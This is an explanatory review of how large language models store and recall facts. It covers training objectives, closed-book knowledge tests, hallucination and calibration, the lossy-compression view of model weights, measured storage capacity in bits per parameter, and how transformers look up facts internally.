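# What language models store: approximate knowledge, training objectives and the accuracy of medical recall

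## How a language model is trained and what it means for it to know something

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them for dates, capitals and drug doses, and often get the right answer without the program looking anything up, so the model must have stored some information about the world during training. But training scores a model on how well it predicts text and, later, on how much reward its answers earn. Neither is the same as being right, and researchers disagree about what the model stores as a result.

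A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. This may partly explain why one model, asked ten times how many Ds the word contains, answered 2 or 3 every time. The model computes probabilities from the tokens by multiplying and adding with its parameters, or weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers. Afterwards they stay fixed, and the model uses the same set for every question.

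A model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". To train the model, developers take existing text and look at the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The quantity that training tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities:

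loss = −(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token to which the model gave probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 nats, one at 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one at 0.01 has a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

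### A bridge with two opening dates

Suppose ten documents in the training text give the year a certain bridge opened. Seven give 1931 and three give 1932, the correct year. Suppose also that the same words precede the year in all ten, and that the year is a single token. If the model puts probability p on 1931 and the rest on 1932, its average loss on that token is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

| Probability on 1931 | Probability on 1932 (true) | Average loss in nats |
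|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where its derivative is zero. A model that put 0.99 on the true year would have a loss more than five times the minimum, and further training would shift its predictions back towards the year in the seven wrong documents. If 1931 had been the true year, every number in the last column would be the same, because the loss depends on what the documents contain, not on when the bridge opened.

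Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that a model that perfectly minimises cross-entropy reproduces the distribution of the text it learned from. This matches the distribution of events in the world only if the text consists of faithful reports. The two can differ even when nobody has written anything false. They cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

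The bridge example leaves out the differences in wording between real documents. A model can use these differences to predict one year in an engineer's report and another in a tourist leaflet. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory text still tend to prefer the correct answer. The arithmetic therefore does not prove that models follow the majority, but it does show that any tendency towards the truth has to come from the text and from how the model fits it, because the loss itself does not favour true statements.

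### The stages of training and what each one scores

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Cross-entropy loss measures its prediction error on each token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. Many developers now add a midtraining stage on further selected text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes one that used 500 billion tokens.

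Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, currently around a million, and train the model to predict the responses. This stage uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, though often only the response tokens count. The loss still measures how well the model predicts a text, so if an example answer dates the bridge to 1931, predicting 1931 lowers the loss whether or not the date is correct.

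Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes whole answers of its own, each answer receives a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its output then serves as the reward. The usual objective is to maximise

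average reward − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had when the stage began, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The score here is predicted human approval. A rater who believes in 1931 will tend to approve of 1931.

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which every prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, so that no noisy reward model could distort the training signal. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the only stage described here whose score depends directly on correctness. It works only for questions with a reliable check, and researchers disagree about whether it changes what a model stores or only what it outputs.

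Developers order and weight the stages differently, and leading models go through many rounds. Reinforcement learning used to add little computation to training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it took about 147,000 processor-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert reports that the compute used for post-training has grown dramatically since.

Lambert also gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a model before and after post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then produces scraps of web pages about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. In this case, at least, the model had learned the fact before post-training.

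### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a document

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone. Products often have other resources. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When such a system gives the right year for the bridge, the year may have come from the weights or from a page it had just fetched.

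Researchers therefore measure parametric knowledge by removing other sources of information. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the name "closed-book question answering" for a test in which the model receives only the question. Adding a passage that contains the answer makes it a test of reading, while adding a search engine makes it a test of searching and reading, with some unknown contribution from the weights.

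*NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models closed-book, with no supporting text, and again with a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Accuracy jumped for every model when the passage was included, even though it came from the models' own training text. Larger models did better closed-book and gained relatively less from the passage. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead trained models on anonymised text. On LAMA, a set of simple factual questions, a three-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3% closed-book, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%.

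A model's score with search cannot substitute for its closed-book score, because the two rank models differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of late 2025 on both. GPT-4.1 scored 51.5% closed-book and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%, but with a search tool GPT-4.1 scored 64.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2%. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between a model's scores does not measure how much search helped. Each closed-book question asks for a single short fact that does not change over time and that Wikipedia supports. The model has therefore very probably seen the answer in training, which makes a wrong answer more informative.

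### What counts as knowing

A right answer may not show that a model knows a fact. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is __" with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Researchers long took a model to know a fact if it could fill in a blank like the first one. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared such practices with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. In the paper's example, a small Llama 3 model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a true belief to be consistent with everything else the model believes. It does know this under a definition that requires a true belief plus a justification, since it could explain the classification step by step.

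They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Asked whether present language models know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. No experiment on a model will settle that disagreement. Most work on factual accuracy uses definitions that refer only to a model's outputs.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding and recall. **Encoding** means that the model's weights store a fact, as shown by its ability to complete the fact in a context like the one it trained on. For example, a model encodes where the band Oasis played its first gig if it can supply "the Boardwalk" when an encyclopedia passage breaks off just before the name. **Recall** means producing an encoded fact in response to ordinary questions, such as "Which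 famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

To measure this, they sampled eight responses to each question and computed the share of correct ones among those a grader could mark right or wrong. A fact counts as encoded if that share exceeds one half on at least one of two tasks that supply the original context. It counts as known only if the share exceeds one half on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction. The encoding tests run without thinking (the intermediate text that many models generate before a final answer), because a model might use it to work out a fact it had never stored. The test covers only true facts, but nothing in training prevents a model from storing a false answer such as "1931" just as firmly.

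A **hallucination** is a plausible false statement produced by a model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Some researchers use the word only for statements with no basis in the training text or the prompt. "1931" is a hallucination under the broader definition but not under this narrower one, because seven documents support it.

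**Abstention** is declining to answer, as when a model replies "I don't know" to the birthday question. Plain accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, so Cheng and colleagues also report accuracy on only the questions a model attempted. On their closed-book test, OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 overall, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined only 1.9%. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was more accurate, 64.3% to 58.2%.

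**Calibration** is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Checking a model's calibration takes many cases. Suppose the documents split seven to three on each of a thousand bridges. A model that matches the text gives each majority answer a probability of 70%, so it is calibrated only if the majority is right about 700 times. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all of the base models it tested, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but that post-training and step-by-step reasoning can each damage calibration. Wagner and Abend object to treating the probability of an output as a confidence, because a model that aims for accuracy should give its best answer every time, however unsure that answer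 is.

### Three views of what the weights hold

One view is that the weights hold a lossy approximation of the training text, compressed so heavily that the model has to fill in missing detail. Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest models have encoded nearly all the facts researchers test them on, and that most of their errors are failures of recall. Kalai and colleagues treat a model as a probability distribution fitted to text. They argue that its errors follow statistically from the fitting and persist because most tests reward guessing.

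## The view that the weights hold a lossy approximation of text

The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 terabytes of text, more than two hundred times the size of the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how much larger training sets have become than the models trained on them. The view that the weights hold a lossy approximation of the text starts from the fact that they are too small to hold a copy of it.

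### What its holders say

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the philosophical version of this view, describing language models as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in human text. If a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the user has really asked which words are likely to come next in English text. The same is true of a user who types "Twinkle twinkle" and gets "little star", or who asks where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed and gets "the Shire". The prediction task does not distinguish between Armstrong's walk, which is a fact about the world, Frodo's return, which is a fact about a novel, and "little star", which is hardly a fact at all.

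Shanahan accepts that a model stores or encodes knowledge in the same sense as an encyclopedia, and he thinks it may encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia records. But he objects to saying that a bare model knows or believes anything, because it has no way to check its words against the world. Some readers took this to mean that models are "just" next-word predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects that reading and says his concern was with how people use words like "belief".

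The best-known version of this view is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It begins with a German construction company that copied a floor plan in 2013. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms measured 14.13. The photocopier saved space by storing one image for regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same. The wrong numbers were sharp and readable, so the error was harder to notice than it would have been on a smudged copy.

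Chiang calls ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, which software then fills in based on the surrounding image. Chiang argues that we should expect a program to fabricate a good deal if it discards 99% of a text and then has to reconstruct it. Because the output is fluent, a reader can find the fabrications only by comparing them with the originals.

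Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls models "giant non-veridical memories", meaning memories with no guarantee of truth. They rebuild an answer word by word according to probabilities, which he calls approximate retrieval, whereas a database returns exactly what someone entered. He concludes that a model isn't guaranteed to reproduce any complete answer, and that its creativity and its hallucinations both come from mixing and matching pieces of text. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, conclude that people should use models as "universal approximate knowledge sources" and have an outside program or an expert check the output. Their evidence that models cannot plan came from GPT-4 and its contemporaries and is out of date for newer models, but the description of memory does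 not depend on it.

In *Caveat Lector*, a warning to lawyers about relying on language models, Mik (2024) writes that the retention of facts and opinions "depends exclusively on their popularity" in the training text, not on whether they are correct. Her example is the phrase "contracts require mens rea". Mens rea, the guilty mind that criminal law requires, has nothing to do with contracts. Mik argues that if the phrase were common enough in the training text, a model asked what a contract is would probably mention it.

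### Graded, lossy and unstable

These writers all treat a model's knowledge as approximate, but "approximate" covers three different claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

**Graded** knowledge is a probability rather than an entry, such as the 0.7 assigned to 1931 in the bridge example. This sense is the closest to Shanahan's. It doesn't imply that the model has lost information, since the probabilities can exactly match the share of documents that give each date.

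Knowledge is **lossy** in Chiang's sense when it has lost detail and the model fills the gap with something plausible. Suppose training had left the model with the decade in which the bridge opened but not the year. If asked for the year, the model would still have to write four digits, and 1934 would be as plausible as any other year in that decade.

**Unstable** knowledge produces answers that change between attempts or with the wording of the question. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. Part of this instability comes from how the software picks tokens. If it samples them according to their probabilities, a model that gives 1931 a probability of 0.7 will sometimes write 1932, but the same weights will produce 1931 every time if the software always picks the most probable token. Changes with wording are harder to explain by token selection.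 A model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany in one sentence and Hamburg in another has stored the correct answer in some form. Such cases are a large part of the evidence for the rival view that models store facts but fail to retrieve them.

Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" combines two senses of approximate, lossy and unstable. Recall can be lossy without being unstable, because a model that had lost the year might still answer 1934 on every attempt and under every wording.

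### How many bits a parameter can hold

Chiang's comparison with compression is more literal than it looks. In information theory, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which a predictor gave probability p. The sum over a text is the model's total cross-entropy loss in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and it is also the length to which a program could compress the text using the model's predictions. Training a model to predict text better therefore also trains it to compress text better. The compression can be lossless, because the model and the encoded text together recover every word, but someone who asks a chatbot a question has only the model.

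Capacity limits what the weights can retain without the code. If each of P parameters carries b usable bits, the model can end training in at most 2^(bP) distinguishable states. If there are more possible sets of facts than states, some sets must leave the model in the same state, and the weights cannot be used to determine which of those sets the model trained on. This follows from counting, but the size of b has to be measured.

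Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store by training them on invented people. One, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They drew each attribute at random, except the city of work, which followed from the employer. A model therefore could not infer Forger's university from her hometown and had to store it. The random draws also let them calculate exactly how much information a biography contains.

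| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

They then trained models from scratch on text about up to 20 million such people. They varied the wording, with 50 sentence templates for each attribute and a random order of sentences, so that a model would rarely or never see the same paragraph twice. To find out how much a model had stored, they looked at its loss on the words that carried facts and ignored the filler around them. The bits stored per person are roughly

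47.6 − (loss on that person's attributes, in bits)

A model that gives every correct value a probability of 1 has no loss and gets credit for all 47.6 bits. A model that guesses evenly among the possible values gets none. A model that has narrowed a birth city from 200 candidates to two equally likely ones has a loss of one bit, and gets credit for 6.64 of the 7.64. The measure therefore counts graded knowledge. (The full formula also credits the model for learning which names exist.)

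In the main experiment, the models had between one million and half a billion parameters, and each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. The best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Capacity changed little with depth, width, the choice between several common designs, or even the removal of the layers that many researchers had thought were the main store of facts. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

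At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. That is enough for about 42 million biographies at 47.6 bits each, or about 40 million if the names are counted too. Allen-Zhu and Li apply the same calculation to a model with seven billion parameters, which could hold 14 billion bits. They roughly estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

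The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends heavily on how often each fact appears in training and what other text is mixed in. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts fell to a twentieth of its level without junk. The next table applies these ratios to a model with a billion parameters.

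| Training text | Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | 2 | 42 million |
| Biographies only | 100 | 1 | 21 million |
| One part biographies, seven parts junk | 1,000 | 0.77 | 16 million |
| One part biographies, seven parts junk | 100 | 0.05 | 1 million |
| The same, with a label on the biographies | 100 | 0.5 | 11 million |

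The label in the last row is a special token placed before every useful passage, like a web address before a Wikipedia article. Nothing in training explicitly identified the token as a marker of useful text. Web text resembles the lower rows more than the first, so the 2 bits are better treated as an upper limit for this kind of fact than as an estimate for any commercial model.

### Why another measurement gave 3.6 bits

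Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so any drop in the loss had to come from memorization. The team trained small models, with up to about 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of sequences until the number of stored bits stopped rising. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

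This figure is consistent with the 2 bits, because the two experiments count different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which the model shortens a description of its training data. That data consists of random sequences, and nobody needs to use one part of a sequence to look up another. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts about named people, which the model must produce in response to the right name however the sentence is worded. The model must use some of its parameters to handle language and link names with attributes, which is barely necessary for random sequences. It therefore makes sense that a model stores fewer bits of usable facts than of raw symbols, although no experiment has measured how much each cause contributes to the difference.

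At 3.6 bits per parameter, the eight-billion-parameter Llama could hold about 29 billion bits. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could hold about one bit for every 520 tokens.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from the web, after removing duplicates so that each passage appeared once. With a small training set, every model could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew past a model's capacity, the share of passages it could complete fell to almost exactly the rate for passages it had never seen, so the ones it still got right were ones it could have predicted anyway. This strongly supports the lossy view for text that appears once. The result doesn't cover sentences that the web repeats thousands of times, because the experiment removed duplicates.

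### Estimating a model's size from what it recalls

Chiang notes that a program can compress a file of a million sums very well by working out the rules of arithmetic and storing a calculator. No such rule gives the year a particular museum was founded. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this difference to measure model size. If a founding year could be any year from 1500 to 2025, specifying it takes about 9 bits, and better training methods can't reduce that number. A model that kept only the decade would store a little under 6 of those bits and would have to guess the year within the decade. The number of obscure facts a model can recall therefore puts a lower limit on how many parameters it has. This is useful to outsiders because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models.

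Bojie Li wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Even a model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest questions. The hardest include questions about computer scientists whose work has between 10 and 50 citations, for which the model must give the person's field and name a real paper, system, institution or co-author. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, he ran the test on 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

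The calculation can be reversed to estimate an unknown model size from a test score. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. The test also counts refusals to answer as missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at about 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.5 at about 892 billion, and Bojie Li attributes such declines to later models refusing to answer more often. The close fit between score and size is also partly due to how he built the test. He sorted the questions using six models of increasing size and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

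A second result, which is harder to explain away, is that factual recall has not measurably improved among models of the same size. Their reasoning scores have risen quickly, and an earlier study estimated that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If factual recall had followed the same trend, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 42 points over the period that Bojie Li examined, September 2023 to June 2026. Across 100 models, they rose by about 4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have evidently found ways to fit more skills into a model of a given size but not more facts such as founding years, as one would expect if the weights have a roughly fixed capacity for arbitrary facts.

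### Which facts survive

Capacity limits how much a model can store, but which facts it stores appears to depend mainly on how often they occur in the training text. Two studies from 2023, both summarised by Bojie Li, established this pattern. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, with an almost perfect fit within one family of models. Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that looking up the answer worked when recall from the weights failed.

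His own results show the same thing level by level. A tenfold larger model gains only 7 points on the easiest questions, because nearly every model already answers them correctly. It gains 30 points on the fourth of the seven levels, but only 2 on the hardest, because hardly any model answers those questions correctly. Mentions on the web fall off steeply from a few famous things to a very long list of obscure ones, and a larger model recalls things further down that list, where many medical facts are found.

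In an anecdote from the same paper, over three years Bojie Li and some colleagues asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could say that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models could list challenges from multiple years. GPT-4o behaved as Chiang's comparison predicts, getting the gist right but inventing the details, while the later models got details right too.

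All this supports Mik's claim that popularity matters, but "exclusively" is too strong. In the junk experiments, labelling the biographies raised the models' capacity to store them tenfold, although each fact appeared as often as before. Varied wording matters as well. Allen-Zhu and Li report earlier work in which models trained on a single fixed wording of each biography could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it. Mik also argues that models lack knowledge too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that wheels are round or that a vase thrown from a window will break. Shanahan holds nearly the opposite, that models capture everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. Counting the sentences that state such facts cannot settle this, since a model may infer the shape of wheels from thousands of sentences about rolling.

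The experiments on capacity don't test whether correctness affects what a model retains, because the true birthday in a synthetic biography is by definition the one in the text. The contracts example is hypothetical, and testing it would require training models on text in which true and false statements compete.

### How facts come and go during training

In the synthetic experiments, a model stores about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and about 2 bits after 1,000. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, not one pass through the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and a pass through a large crawl of the web a million times. A minor bridge might appear ten times in all, far less often than any fact in their main experiments.

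The design of a model affects how fast it learns more than how much it can eventually hold. After 1,000 exposures, the common designs stored about the same amount. After 100, models built like Llama or Mistral stored about 1.3 times less than those built like GPT-2. In further tests, most of the gap came from one type of layer that is harder to train. Other researchers have since adopted the biographies as a standard test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in the same series, stops at 100 exposures because longer training tends to bring all designs to a similar level. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the test to models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Size also affects the speed of learning. According to Bojie Li's summary, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that models with seven billion parameters acquired facts much more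 effectively than models with one billion.

In the experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, the models retained less about each passage and got better at predicting text in general. The researchers mention a theory, which they don't claim to have shown, that a model which can no longer store each passage separately has to share parameters between passages, and that this sharing produces general patterns. If so, models lose particular details and learn general patterns through the same process, which would fit Chiang's account of compression well.

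The junk experiments show a similar competition between facts, in which extra exposures protect the useful ones. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, capacity with junk is lower by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, 3 at 300, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000. Later training can also cause losses, and Bojie Li cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models retained fewer facts after successive rounds of fine-tuning.

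### A hundred million statements from one model

Most tests of a model's knowledge cover facts the researchers already had in mind. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, instead tried to get a model to write out all the facts it held. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush as short statements such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". They then asked for facts about MIT and every other named thing in the answer, and continued this way for ten rounds. The process took 27 hours and cost about $3,500, including trial runs. The model returned statements about 2.9 million of the 5.8 million things they asked about. The resulting collection, which they call GPTKB, contains 101 million statements.

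To check a sample of the statements, the researchers searched the web for each one and gave the top five excerpts to a second language model, which judged whether the excerpts supported the statement.

| Verdict on the statement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 31% |
| Plausible | 61% |
| Implausible | 1% |
| False | 7% |

The important figure is the 61% of statements that were consistent with the excerpts but not confirmed by them. It is hard to interpret because some of these statements will be true facts that the five search results didn't cover, while others will be the kind of believable invention that Chiang describes. About four in five of the statements that could be judged true or false from the excerpts were true, but those are probably the better-documented ones. The share of correct statements in the whole collection could be anywhere from roughly a third to more than nine tenths.

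Checking whether the things themselves existed is more informative. Search results confirmed that 74% existed, made another 9% plausible and gave no support for 17%. The confirmed share fell with each round away from Vannevar Bush, to about 70% in the tenth. Among fictional characters, the model had continued series on its own, with entries such as Agent 71 and Agent 72. It had apparently learned what such a list looks like and kept producing items after the real ones ran out.

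GPT-4o-mini was also inconsistent. It used 788,000 different names for relations, many of them variants of each other such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and 103,000 names for types of things. Hu and colleagues merged these into 567,000 relations and 4,715 types. They also had to merge duplicate people, such as John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy. The model wrote each answer separately, without the fixed scheme that makes every entry in a database use the same terms.

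The method affected GPTKB's results to some extent. The prompt included a suggested number of statements based on how well known the subject was, and 860,000 subjects ended up with ten statements each. A model that can recall only six facts about a village is likely to invent four more when prompted for ten, so GPTKB may contain more invented statements than the same model would produce when answering ordinary questions.

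Limited capacity probably does not fully explain the errors. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, but outside estimates put it at around eight billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, that would leave about 158 bits for every statement in GPTKB, while an attribute in the synthetic biographies needs about 8 on average. The model must also store language, skills and much else, and many of these facts will have appeared in its training data far fewer than 1,000 times. Even so, the comparison suggests that how often a fact appeared, and what appeared around it, mattered more than the model's capacity.

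### Whether a lossy store can hold exact facts

Critics of the view can point out that lossy compression does not blur everything equally. A photograph saved as a JPEG may lose the texture of a wall but keep a street sign legible. Even in Chiang's own example, the photocopier got one of the three rooms right. A store that is lossy as a whole may still hold a particular fact exactly.

Language models can recall facts almost perfectly while predicting tokens by probability. In the synthetic biography experiments, models trained with 1,000 exposures did so when the facts required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. These models predicted one token at a time, just as Shanahan and Kambhampati describe. A probability very close to 1 is still graded, but in practice it works like a database entry. Kambhampati is right that this mechanism does not guarantee a correct answer, but that does not make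 an error likely.

Chiang also said the comparison would stop applying if models produced text good enough to train other models. Allen-Zhu and Li met this condition on a small scale. They had Llama 2 rewrite each biography 40 times, sometimes with invented additions, and models trained on the rewritten versions stored nearly as much per parameter as the others. The rewriting did little of the damage that repeated photocopying does to an image. However, Llama 2 had the correct facts in its prompt, so the experiment tested whether it could reword facts rather than recall them.

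Defenders of the view can reply that perfect recall occurred under conditions that real text seldom meets. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, no document contradicted another, and there was no junk. With junk included and only 100 exposures per fact, the same billion-parameter model would hold about one million biographies instead of 42 million. The web contains far more rare facts than common ones, and people most need to ask about the rare ones. A model also writes exact and reconstructed facts in the same confident prose, so a reader who can't tell them apart has to check both.

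How much this reply matters depends on how many of the facts people ask about are stored only approximately. Many seem to be for GPT-4o-mini and the outlying entries in GPTKB. For the largest models the share may be small, since Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encode nearly all the facts they tested. When a model has encoded a fact and still gives the wrong answer, lost detail cannot be the reason.

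## The view that facts are stored and errors are failures of recall

A knowledge base is a database of facts that a program can query. It typically stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), and extracting these from text takes a chain of specialised software. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base without that software. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly.

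Their best model, BERT-large, had only 340 million parameters and was trained to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia. On a set of general questions reworded as gaps, the right word was among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base built with purpose-trained software. Petroni and colleagues also found that some wordings of a gap worked better than others, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on the models' knowledge. The view that errors are failures of recall grew from this argument, because a model that fails on one wording might still succeed on another.

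A single right answer also does not show that a model has stored a fact. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) altered the same test by adding a negation to each sentence or putting a wrong word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to a later review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements, and the model could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording. So researchers began to look for stored facts inside the network.

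### How a network looks up a fact

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token in the text, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector of each token separately. The layer adds both results to what was there before:

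new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed a fact through these layers in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 statements per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. They then blocked parts of the computation and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The lookup had three steps:

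1. The subject's name builds up a representation. In the early layers, the MLPs add related information to the vector at the last token of the name. When the researchers translated GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" back into words, the top results included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject came from Wikipedia passages about it.
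2. The relation, here "is owned by", passes to the last token of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking this transfer cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token reads the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the subject's vector. Blocking access to the subject at this stage cut the probability by up to 60%.

The researchers observed this kind of readout in about 70% of predictions.

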